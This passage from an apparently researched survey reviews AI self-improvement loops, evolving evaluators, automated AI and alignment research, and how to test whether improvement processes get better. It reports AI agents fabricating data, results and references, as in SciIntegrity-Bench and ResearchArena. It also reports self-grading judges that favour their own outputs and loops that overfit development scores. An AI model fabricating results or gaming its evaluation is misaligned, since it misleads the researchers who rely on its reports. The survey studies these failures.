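The clearest gain came on DeepSWE, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks. The system added an evolving code reviewer to the ordinary tests, and the resulting agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the agent from a similar search with fixed evaluators. The final score came from tests, so a lenient reviewer could not have inflated it.

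The result for proof writing was more ambiguous. Human grades for olympiad proofs served as the reference. Three AI graders, one of them from the system itself, then marked new proofs out of seven.

| Prover | Average grade | At least 6 out of 7 | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-engineered | 4.07 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Search with fixed evaluators | 3.73 | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | 4.33 | 61.7% | 48.3% |

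Without the system's own grader, the average for the system's prover falls to 4.03, against 4.08 for the human-engineered prover. These averages imply that the system's grader gave its own prover's proofs about 4.9 and the human-engineered prover's about 4.1. The standard errors are around 0.4, so the two provers are effectively tied, though the human-engineered one earned full marks more often. However, the system's grader was the most accurate of those tested against human grades, so it may have recognised merits that the others missed. Human grades for the new proofs would be needed to settle this.

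In paper writing, four AI reviewers accepted an average of 40.5% of the evolved writer's papers, compared with 21.8% for the baseline. Without the system's own reviewer, the averages are about 44% and 26%, so that reviewer's bias does not explain the gain. But no person reviewed the papers, and Zhou's experiment showed that AI judges from different families can easily accept the same errors.

Iacob and colleagues found and corrected one shared bias. An evolved reviewer from the baseline accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. They collected AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates but was somewhat less accurate. This correction assumes that the AI-written papers deserved rejection. If later papers were better, the same reward would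 teach reviewers to overlook the improvement.

Chen, Wang and Qu count at least five separate lines of research in 2026 that improve evaluators alongside the systems they grade. The hope is that these evaluators can replace fixed ones, which an improving system eventually outgrows. They cite A-Evolve-Training, which stopped relying on its own misleading score, as a first sign that this is possible. They worry that whatever evaluates the evaluator will have the same faults, which they describe as giving the self-confirming loop "a second story".

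The evidence so far favours evaluators that learn from information outside the self-improvement loop. The trained verifier learned from reference solutions and the Red Queen system from labelled examples. After its initial training, the meta-judge had only its own judgements to learn from, and it became steadily more biased. These experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but they give little reason to expect an evaluator to stay accurate without outside information.

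### Judging research proposals

Some tasks require a decision before there is an answer to check it against. A research agent, for example, must decide which experiments are worth running before it has any results. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can at least recognise a badly designed experiment.

The benchmark draws on papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, between 2022 and 2026. A model extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan from each paper, without the results. The conference's reviewers had scored each paper for soundness, and the benchmark includes only papers on which they broadly agreed and whose scores were not middling. This leaves 641 sound and 458 unsound proposals.

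Twelve models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals on average, but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. Filtering with a model that had these average rates would raise the share of sound proposals from 58% to about 63%, which would barely justify using the filter.

When the models were told to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong, their approval rate fell to 19.9% for unsound proposals, but also to 36.2% for sound ones. GPT-5.4, which had the best balance under the ordinary instructions, rejected everything under the stricter ones. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, rejecting 72% of unsound proposals and approving 66% of sound ones. Whether stricter instructions help therefore depends on the model.

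The conference reviewers had seen the results, which may have influenced their scores. Ho and colleagues therefore asked twelve researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone, with one researcher judging each proposal. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. The study does not show how well people would do on the same test, and it covers only machine learning. Newer models may do better than the twelve models tested.

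The models could detect obvious flaws in method. When the researchers gave 100 sound proposals experiments that plainly did not match their hypotheses, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It had difficulty with flaws that take careful reading to find.

### Choosing what to pursue

Chen, Wang and Qu point out that judging a research question is a form of verification, so researchers can build benchmarks for it and train models to do it better. Thinking of a question is different because it requires deciding what the options are, and sometimes noticing that a familiar question no longer deserves the effort. Even a perfect evaluator would not help if all the proposals addressed the same unimportant problem.

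The fourth failure mode in their survey, after the self-confirming loop, model collapse and the narrowing of practice problems, is "frame lock-in". Even with a reliable evaluator, varied data and stable training, a loop can keep optimizing for an objective that no longer matters. For example, the coding agent mentioned earlier keeps improving on a benchmark that no longer resembles its users' work.

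Failures other than a stale objective can also be invisible from inside the loop. In Zhou's experiment, the pass rate rose just as it would have if the model had learned mathematics, and only checking against answers hidden from the model showed that it had not. Chen, Wang and Qu therefore draw too sharp a contrast when they argue that the other three failures leave traces in quantities the loop already tracks, whereas a stale objective can only be seen from outside. A stale objective is still harder to detect, because there is no list of right answers to hide and somebody has to ask whether the task is worth doing.

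Direct evidence is scarce. The most relevant study in the survey gave agents detailed records of earlier failed attempts at open-ended research tasks. The records sped up progress but could keep a capable agent from trying anything outside the earlier approach. A laboratory could guard against this by withholding the records from some of its agents and comparing what the two groups try.

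## Automating AI research

AI research is a loop of proposing ideas, testing them and keeping the ones that work, and AI systems now run large parts of it. They do best when a program can score the result, as in the search for faster code, and much worse on open-ended studies, where someone has to judge whether the evidence answers the question.

### Searching for better programs

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in *Nature* in January 2024, combined a language model with an automatic scorer to search for programs. One of its targets was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points one can choose from a many-dimensional grid without any three lying on a line. FunSearch wrote programs that choose the points, and according to Chen, Wang and Qu, it improved on the known results.

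AlphaEvolve, which followed in 2025, applies the same idea to code in any programming language. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection:

1. Set up: a person describes the problem, writes a simple starting program and supplies an evaluator that can score any candidate.
2. Mutate: the system draws some of the better programs from its population, and a language model writes changed versions of them.
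3. Score: the evaluator runs each new version.
4. Select: programs that work and score well join the population. Then the system returns to the second step.

Suppose the goal is to fit parcels into as few vans as possible. The starting program might load parcels in order of arrival, and a mutated version might load the largest first. The evaluator runs both programs on a thousand sample deliveries and counts the vans each one uses.

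If AlphaEvolve kept only its best program, every later one would be a variation on it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the system uses techniques that balance score against variety. These include letting several groups of programs evolve separately and keeping the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one. The archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine serves the same purpose.

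The search procedure can matter as much as the model. Chen, Wang and Qu describe LEVI, a system whose better search lets it use smaller models without finding worse programs. They therefore caution against crediting such gains to the model's ability to improve itself.

### How much AlphaEvolve saved Google

According to Google DeepMind's 2025 report on AlphaEvolve, a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, because it leaves fewer machines with spare memory but no spare processors, or the reverse. The report also states that faster code for multiplying matrices, the main operation in a language model, sped up one component of Gemini's training by 23% and cut total training time by 1%.

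The second saving feeds back more directly into AI research, since AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to write its programs. But it is small, and would shorten a 100-day training run by one day. The improved component runs much faster, but it seems to account for only about a twentieth of the training time.

Chen, Wang and Qu call AlphaEvolve the clearest existing example of AI output "compounding into AI development". The Google figures show only that the output feeds back into AI development. For savings to compound, each one has to make later discoveries larger or easier. If training models 1% faster made the next search 1% more productive, the next saving would be 1.01% instead of 1%, a difference too small to notice. To demonstrate compounding, researchers would have to run searches with and without the earlier discoveries and compare the results. Neither the survey nor the Google report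 contains such a comparison.

Other projects search for programs that matter more to AI research. POISE, for example, searches for new reinforcement-learning algorithms for training language models. A better algorithm could improve the model that runs the next search, whereas faster matrix multiplication only makes that model cheaper to train.

### Training a 30-billion-parameter model

Evaluating a program for loading vans takes seconds, but evaluating a method of training a large model means training the model, which can take days or weeks, so a system cannot try thousands of candidates and keep the best. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) built a system for this slower kind of search. It handled post-training, the stage that gives a model skills such as reasoning after it has learned to predict text. They tested it on a 30-billion-parameter version of NVIDIA's Nemotron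 in a public competition on logic puzzles.

1. Copy: eight agents each receive a copy of a training setup that people wrote and checked.
2. Experiment: one agent runs the setup unchanged, to measure how much scores vary by chance. The other seven each explore a different kind of change, such as the mix of training data. They launch the training runs, fix failures and evaluate the results.
3. Compare: another agent gathers the results, along with scores from the competition's leaderboard, into a report.
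4. Redirect: an orchestrating agent uses the report to rewrite the search policy for the next round. It can drop lines of work and add to a list of dead ends, but it cannot edit the instructions that govern it.

Each round starts from the original setup, and the agents keep no memory of earlier rounds. Shi and colleagues first tried a design modelled on a human team, with separate agents for data, training and evaluation. They attribute its failure partly to random variation that built up as agents worked from each other's unfinished results.

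The successful version ran for four rounds over several weeks, with nobody intervening.

| Round | Main approach | Development score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Human-written setup | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Better basic training settings | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Combining improvements | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | Raising the development score | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Changes meant to carry over to the leaderboard | 0.89 | 0.86 |

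The best human entry had 0.87, and the system ranked 8th of about 4,000 entries when Shi and colleagues wrote their report.

In the third round, the agents raised the development score mainly by training on equation puzzles, where the model looked weakest. Its score on those puzzles rose from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score barely changed. When the system then gave equation puzzles less weight, the development score for them fell but the leaderboard score did not, so weakness on these puzzles had not been limiting the leaderboard score. For the fourth round, the orchestrating agent asked for changes that might lower the development score while raising the leaderboard score.

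Shi and colleagues consider this a discovery about how to do the research, but that seems too strong. The system usefully worked out where the development score had gone wrong. However, the orchestrating agent already had fixed, human-written instructions to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch the gap between the two scores.

The leaderboard score also helped guide each round, so it was not an independent check. Some of the final one-point gain could be luck, because Shi and colleagues ran the campaign only once and found considerable variation between training runs.

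Shi and colleagues don't claim to have achieved recursive self-improvement. They say any system that deserves the label must eventually be able to post-train a frontier-class model from start to finish, and they call their result "one datapoint of that bar being cleared". The model they trained did not conduct the next round of research. Only the search policy and its record of findings carried over. By contrast, AIDE² edits the research agent's own tools and instructions. Shi and colleagues have also used their system on models with 120 and 550 billion parameters, but there are no human results for comparison.

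### Choosing the training data

*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested agents mainly on one part of AI research, choosing training data, and kept the model, the training code and the tests fixed. Each of four agents worked on six benchmarks, with up to 16 hours and $500 of training per benchmark. After each attempt, the agent saw how the trained model had done and could revise the data.

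| Benchmark | Untrained base model | Worst agent's result | Best agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 12% | 33% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7% | 5% | 22% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder repairs) | 0% | 1% | 9% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 61% | 52% | 65% |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 30% | 33% | 53% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 1% | 6% | 20% |

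In 20 of the 24 combinations, the chosen model did better than the base model. The agents picked their final models using the same tasks that produced these scores, so the gains on new tasks may be smaller. The agents also had help from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the worked examples in every run.

It is less clear that the agents learned from feedback. Meng and colleagues report that a later attempt beat the first in 14 of 24 runs, or 58%. But if a run had four attempts that differed only by luck, one of the three later attempts would be the best 75% of the time. The median run had four or five valid attempts, so 58% is no better than chance would produce.

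The paper's other main statistic is also less informative than it seems. Of the 23 runs that continued after their best attempt, 18 ended with a worse attempt and five with an equal one. None could have ended with a better one, because that attempt would then have been the best. The figure does show that agents rarely knew when to stop, and on Terminal-Bench they spent between $24 and $97 after reaching their best score. Individual runs are more persuasive evidence of learning. On AIME, Claude Sonnet 5 stayed below 15% for eight attempts and then jumped to 55%.

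Meng and colleagues also tried something closer to self-improvement, in which an agent running on Kimi K2.6 chose data to train the same model. Before this training, the model solved 33% of a set of software tasks. Over seven attempts, the agent raised its trained version's score from 8% to 21%, partly by fixing mistakes in how it had formatted the data, but it never matched the original model. Its best version scored 22%, after training so light that the score should have stayed close to 33%. Chance or some difference in how the tests ran may therefore explain part of the shortfall.

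Later systems do better at this kind of work. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports higher scores than earlier automated methods on all four small models it trained. With a Gemma model, its weighted average across seven tests was 35.7, compared with 31.9 for the best earlier method. *RecurSciBench* (2026) covers data analysis in four scientific fields and finds that the benefit of self-improvement depends on both the agent and the field.

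### Automated alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Some of it has a measurable target, such as how often a model deceives users, and can therefore use the same kind of loop. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), an August study by Anthropic, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devise and test ways to reduce ten alignment failures, one at a time, through post-training. The failures included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

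They reduced all ten without making the models less capable. The best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models more than four times as large.

Anthropic compared the agents' methods with ideas from experienced human researchers, scoring each by how much of the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect score it closed. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, and the human researchers 20%. For a model that starts at 60%, that would mean reaching 94% with the agents' methods and 68% with the human researchers' ideas. On average, the agents overtook the best human ideas after six hours of repeated testing. Part of their lead may therefore come from trying many variations, which is a real advantage but does not show that their initial ideas were better.

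In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 post-trained an early version of Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples. The resulting model's alignment scores on the ten failures were close to those of the released model. This experiment is nearer to recursion than A-Evolve-Training because one Claude model helped train another. But it covered only those ten failures, and it does not show that Sonnet could have done the rest of Opus's alignment training.

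"Well-characterized" is an important qualifier in the title, because each failure already had a benchmark, so people had already noticed and defined it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers tasks that have no such benchmark. For example, suppose agents have to argue that a new model is safe to deploy. Their evidence might look convincing but contain a systematic error that neither they nor the people checking it can see. Even if the agents were doing their best, developers could end up trusting a model that they had failed to align.

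### Agents that write papers

The AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI presented in 2024, attempted the whole research process. It proposed ideas in three areas of machine learning, ran the experiments, wrote the papers and reviewed them, for about $15 a paper. In 2025, Sakana AI submitted three papers written by a second version to a workshop at the ICLR conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana AI withdrew it as agreed beforehand.

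An accepted paper is weak evidence of research ability, because reviewers disagree so much. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again. Automated papers are also cheap enough to submit in bulk. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, someone who submits twenty has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance, and can leave the rejections unreported.

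Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, examined the work behind papers written by AI agents. In their project, ResearchArena, three commercial coding agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, 117 in all. One automated reviewer saw only the manuscripts. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code and logs, and the researchers themselves checked the papers against those files.

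| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper does not match its own files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fake or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |

On the manuscript alone, Claude Code's papers scored about the same as the average human submission to ICLR, which scored 5.42. But the reviewer that gave these scores could hardly tell good papers from bad ones. It scored papers that ICLR had accepted only 0.25 points higher than those it had rejected, while human reviewers scored them 1.52 points higher. This comparison favors the human reviewers, because their scores helped decide which papers ICLR accepted. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading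 conference.

Codex rarely reported numbers that its files did not support, but it often ran small pilot studies that could not establish much. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, spent the least time running them, and sometimes invented the missing results. When Codex repeated eight of the topics on much faster hardware, its average score fell slightly.

### Honesty when a task cannot be done

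*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested whether models make things up when research goes wrong. No model could honestly complete its 33 tasks, so the right response was to admit this. One task asked the model to analyse sensor readings from a file that contained column headings but no data. Claude reported loading 2,400 rows, gave an average bearing temperature and drew up a maintenance schedule for pumps that did not exist.

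Across seven models and 231 runs, the "overall integrity problem rate" was 34.2%, which includes runs that the graders considered badly done but not dishonest. Explicit misconduct occurred in 36 runs (15.6%), including one of Claude's and twelve of Kimi's. These rates apply only to situations designed to tempt a model into misconduct, and such situations should be far less common in ordinary research.

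When Yang and colleagues removed the pressure to complete the task from the instructions, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. The models still invented data just as often, but they usually disclosed it. A researcher who read the whole report could then discard the result, but an automated loop that uses only the final number would still include it.

No model was found to have looked at test answers or reported only its favourable results. Many machine learning texts warn against both practices, and the models may have learned from those texts to avoid them.

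### Open questions and expert judges

Writing a paper on a topic of one's choice is easier than answering a particular hard question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The agents could not look up the answers, and the original researchers graded the agents' papers.

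Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and a separate budget for experiments. It could search the web, run code, rent computing power and request reviews from other AI systems. The researchers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They needed human help only for logistics and one software bug. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Even the agents' first hypotheses resembled those of the original researchers.

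The agents made poor decisions about what to do with their results. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests, then presented the failures as findings. One of the researchers, Viet Nguyen, objected that a few unsuccessful signals could not show that no useful signal exists. Both agents also finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

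Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate, and the result is not good evidence that AI can judge research better than it can do it. By contrast, the models in SoundnessBench approved most unsound proposals.

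The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had their own preferred answers. However, a further run with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness failed in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant attempt to misrepresent results. The agents started with ambitious claims and dropped them when the evidence went against them, which suggests that the fabrication in the other two studies may be avoidable.

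### What AI companies report

In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page document on the models' capabilities and safety doesn't mention this help.

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene.

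Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". According to its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, that share was 26% as of August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure cannot be compared with OpenAI's milestone, which is a claim about what a system can do.

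Neither measures how much faster research is going. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI, which is consistent with the 26%. If that figure were a share of working time, Claude finished its part instantly, and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check Claude's work.

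The rapid rise since February is harder to dismiss, because if the ratings are even roughly consistent over time, Claude has taken on a much larger share of the work within six months. An outside group could test this by rating a sample of the same projects without using Claude.

### Who chooses the question

In all the successful cases so far, people chose the goal and kept revising it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, and found that they spent months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. In the van example, the first winning program might put heavy boxes on top of fragile ones. The expert would then realise that the evaluator needed a rule about weight, which had seemed too obvious to write down.

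AI systems do make smaller choices about direction. A-Evolve-Training decided which kinds of change to abandon, and the agents in ResearchArena chose their own questions within a topic. Each agent's choices depended more on its own habits than on the topic. Kimi Code proposed a new method in 79% of its papers, while 87% of Codex's papers were empirical studies. The human inspection in ResearchArena focused on integrity, which is easier to verify than novelty, so it gives little information about whether the questions were worth asking.

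OpenAI says that its people still set research priorities, but this describes how the company works and does not prove that an AI system could not set them. In most experiments, researchers give agents the question because there would otherwise be no agreed way to score the answer, so these experiments cannot show how well agents would choose their own questions. The best evidence of a limit comes from Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents had a good question and reasonable first ideas but could not tell when an idea deserved a better test.

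## Testing whether the improvement process itself gets better

Most of the experiments described so far compare a system before and after a series of changes. If the later version does better on a fair test, the developers have a better product, but they still don't know whether the same process would work again or whether it has become better at producing improvements. Chen, Zhu and Zheng built their October 2026 census around this distinction between claims about a product and claims about the process behind it.

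### Five claims and the experiments they need

Suppose a program rewrites a customer-service agent's prompts and also revises the instructions that the program itself follows. After ten rounds, the agent solves 70% of cases, up from 50%. The developers could make any of five claims about this result, and each needs a different experiment.

| Claim | Meaning | Experiment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final agent beats the first one | Test both on cases that played no part in choosing the changes, at equal running cost and with an independent grader |
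| Accumulation | The agent improved over successive rounds | Test versions from several rounds on one fixed set of unused cases |
| Repeatability | The process also works on another attempt | Run all ten rounds at least twice from the same start, and test each final agent |
| Improver gain | The rewriting program makes better changes than it used to | Give the old and new programs the same agent and budget, and test the agents they produce |
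| Compounding | The rewriting program's gains keep growing | Repeat the previous experiment over many rounds, and report the total cost |

Testing a final agent five times measures how much its results vary, but only another complete run of the improvement process can show whether the first run was lucky. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a study of agents that keep a record of earlier repairs, notes that, apart from one dedicated experiment, each of its conditions is a single complete run, and that the five attempts at each task don't measure how much such runs differ.

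The claims are also largely independent. A rewriting program could get better while the agent's gains shrink, because the agent is already close to solving every case. The first three claims can be true even if the rewriting program never changes. Many useful systems work this way, and developers who claim only a better product need only the first experiment.

These standards come mainly from two earlier surveys. Hao Wu and colleagues proposed protected test tasks, repeated runs and a "paired probe" that applies earlier and later improvers to the same starting systems. Wang, Hou and colleagues argued that each kind of change needs an audit suited to it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng turned these principles into a checklist, applied it to published studies, and added three arguments for why weaker evidence is not enough.

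### How useless changes can look like progress

The first argument concerns luck. Suppose a loop scores its starting system and then N proposals, and accepts a proposal whenever it beats the best score so far. None of the proposals makes any real difference, so the scores vary only by chance. The first proposal has a 1/2 chance of beating the starting system. The second has a 1/3 chance of scoring highest of the three, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes is therefore

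1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1),

which is 4.2 for 99 proposals and 6.5 for 1,000.

Selecting the highest of many noisy scores also raises the reported score, even if no change helped. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the highest of 100 scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the true value. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the loop would report a gain of 5 points for changes that did nothing, while the expected gain on new tasks would be zero. The false gain depends on the total number of candidates scored, so ten rounds with ten candidates inflate the result as much as a hundred rounds with one.

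Real loops don't fit this model exactly, because candidates are usually tested on the same tasks and so share some of their luck. If they shared all of it, useless proposals would tie with the starting system and the loop would accept none of them. But the effect occurs in practice. When 23 of the best candidates from a system called Athanor were re-evaluated, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones for 19 of them.

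Testing the final system on unused tasks removes this false gain on average. Researchers can also measure it with a null control, which runs the same loop with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot help. If the null control gains 4 points and the real loop gains 5, most of the apparent improvement is probably luck.

### When the audit shares the judge's bias

New tasks are not enough if the audit's grader makes the same mistakes as the judge inside the loop. Let b be the judge's systematic error on a system, and λ the extent to which the grader shares it. On average,

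audited gain = true gain + λ(b(final) − b(start)).

In the earlier example of a judge that rewarded long essays, true quality fell by 5 points while the judge's error grew by 12. A grader that shares half of this bias (λ = 0.5) would report a gain of 1 point, and only a grader with λ = 0 would report the full loss.

Choosing a grader from another company does not guarantee a low λ, since Zhou found that judges from several model families accepted many of the same wrong answers. To estimate λ, researchers need a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's, such as a program that checks the answers or a panel of experts. Open-ended tasks often have no such reference, which is a problem for the audit as well as the loop.

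### A better improver or an easier starting point

The third argument applies even when every score is accurate. Suppose agents A and B both score zero. A lacks the knowledge it needs, while B knows the answers but gives them in the wrong format. Both the old and new improvers would raise A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If the developers see the old improver work on A and the new one work on B, the new one looks better by 0.7, although the two are equally good.

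This situation arises in an ordinary run because the system and its improver change together. Each version of the improver works only on the version of the system that exists at the time. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a better improver can produce smaller gains when the system has little room left to improve.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that if the state of the system completely determines which improver works on it, more runs of the same kind can't show whether the improver has an effect. The data would be identical if the improver had no effect and some systems were simply easier to improve than others. Random variation could break this strict assumption by leading two runs to the same system with different improvers. That would allow some comparison, but researchers can't rely on it happening.

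The most direct solution is a same-start comparison, in which an earlier and a later improver get identical copies of one system and the same budget. Equal starting scores are not enough, as A and B show. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* adds that the later improver must also produce a real gain. Otherwise, an improver that lowers a robot's score by 2 points would count as progress over one that lowers it by 5.

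Researchers more often run the whole loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with a fixed one, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents experiments. This shows whether letting the improver change produces better results. But the improvers in the two runs are soon working on different systems, so the comparison does not show whether the later improver would beat the earlier one on the same system.

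### What the census found

Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 173 records in their search, read 124 in full, and included the 114 that ran an improvement loop and evaluated the result, whether or not the loop succeeded. The figures below refer to the 90 studies that describe their own system as recursive self-improvement.

| Evidence reported | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation beyond the development tasks, even if only partly separate | 81 of 90 | 90% |
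| Evaluation on tasks unused for any selection | 54 of 90 | 60% |
| Comparison with another method at the same budget | 33 of 90 | 37% |
| At least two complete runs with audited results | 20 of 90 | 22% |
| Null control | 17 of 90 | 19% |
| Audits over several rounds, among studies claiming accumulation | 27 of 45 | 60% |
| Same-start comparison at a matched budget, among studies claiming a better improver | 4 of 26 | 15% |

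Despite the low figure in the last row, 23 of the 26 studies report some comparison involving the improver, and the new process came out ahead in 22 of them. Three used the same starting system but did not state that the budgets were equal, seven compared a changing improver with a fixed one, and another nine tested something else, such as the benefit of letting an evaluator adapt. Most of these comparisons therefore did not test what the researchers claimed.

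Gains can be much larger on development tasks than on unused tasks. The Mendel Gödel Machine rose from about 51% to 93% on the 60 Polyglot tasks that guided its search, while the same harness gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on two benchmarks not used in the search. Results were less encouraging on *RecurSciBench*, which tests agents on scientific data analysis. Across 24 agent versions that had gone through self-improvement, the overall change on test tasks ranged from −3.34% to +2.62%, and half of the versions got worse. One agent system improved in all six of its versions, while another declined in all six.

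Only 26 of the 90 studies report development and audit scores in a form that would reveal a disagreement between them, and 22 of those 26 show at least a partial one. This proportion is not a failure rate, because researchers may be more likely to publish both scores after noticing a disagreement, and some of the cases concern a baseline or a rejected candidate instead of the proposed method.

### How reliable the counts are

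The language model that helped with the first coding made many mistakes. A person who independently coded a random sample of 30 studies disagreed with the model on 177 of 900 entries. A third reader, who did not know which codes came from whom, agreed with the person in 174 of those cases.

The errors mostly made the studies look better than they were. Among the 22 studies in the final human-coded sample that use the label "recursive self-improvement" for their own work, 45% tested on tasks unused for selection, compared with 60% in the full census, and 14% audited two or more runs, compared with 22%. The sample is small, but it suggests that the census figures are somewhat too high. The count of same-start comparisons is more reliable, because an independent coder checked every study that claimed a better improver.

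Chen, Zhu and Zheng also had a single reader settle disagreements, so the corrected codes reflect one person's interpretation of the rules. Their search looked for a specific phrase, so it left out similar work under other names. They partly address this with a separate set of 20 well-known works, 18 of which the search had missed. Five of the 20 works repeated their runs. Eight claimed to produce a better improver, but only one of those compared improvers from the same starting point and with the same budget.

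The census counts the experiments that papers report, so its low figures mean that many claims about the process remain untested. That is a reason to doubt those claims, but it does not show that they are false or that current loops fail, because a method that nobody has rerun may still be repeatable.

### STOP and MetaRSI

STOP, a 2024 system by Zelikman and colleagues, is the one well-known work that compares improvers from the same starting point. It begins with a seed improver, a program that uses a language model to improve other programs, and runs the seed on its own code. STOP then tests whether the new improver is better by giving each version the same tasks and the same initial solutions. The self-improved version did better than the seed with GPT-4 as the language model, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, which are weaker models.

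This is good evidence that an improver can improve itself, at least on programming tasks with a suitable model. It also shows that success can depend on the model. If an improver rewrites itself badly, its mistakes affect everything it later edits, so a weak model may do more harm by editing the improver than by editing an ordinary program.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* describes a newer system, MetaRSI, with more parts to improve. It can generate training data, edit the harness or train the model. A scheduler decides which of these to do next and can revise how each one proposes changes. Each period, called a term, ends when its budget runs out. Another agent then reviews the results and rewrites the scheduler's policy. The same 35-billion-parameter Qwen model is used for all of these roles, so no stronger model acts as a teacher.

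The order of operations mattered even within one term. MetaRSI raised the average score on four coding, science and mathematics benchmarks by 10.9 points, compared with 7.3 for the best fixed order of the same three operations and 4.5 for an order chosen at random.

The same-start comparison used two copies of the system produced by the first term. The original improver worked on one copy and the updated improver on the other, with the same budget and protected test data. The original improver added 4.9 points, and the updated one added 7.2. Since everything else was equal, the 2.3-point difference is evidence that the improver got better.

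Over five terms, each with a fresh budget, the version that updated its improver gained 26.2 points in total and the version that didn't gained 20.7, but the gains per term shrank in both, so the result is not evidence of compounding. Gains first fell below about 1.5 points per term in the fifth term with updates and in the fourth without them. If the two versions were 2.3 points apart after the second term, the remaining three terms added only about one point each to the lead. The two versions also began those later terms from different systems, so the difference in their later gains can't be attributed to the improver alone.

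The other two of the four studies are Sivia, which compared two ways of updating the same skill, and MASS, which compared a model before and after one generation of training as an optimiser. The results of both favoured the later improver. In MASS, AI judges found gains but two benchmarks with executable tests showed none, so a bias shared with the judges could explain part of the result.

### AIDE² and the cost of a clear answer

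AIDE² shows how hard a same-start comparison can be, even when researchers set out to make one. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, by Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, describes AIDE² as a system with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for tasks such as training a model, on a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's own code. The system grades each rewritten agent on data the agent cannot see, and keeps the new version if its grade beats the best so far.

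The main run lasted eight days and produced 99 rewrites. The system accepted seven of them, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that people had developed over two years scored 0.749.

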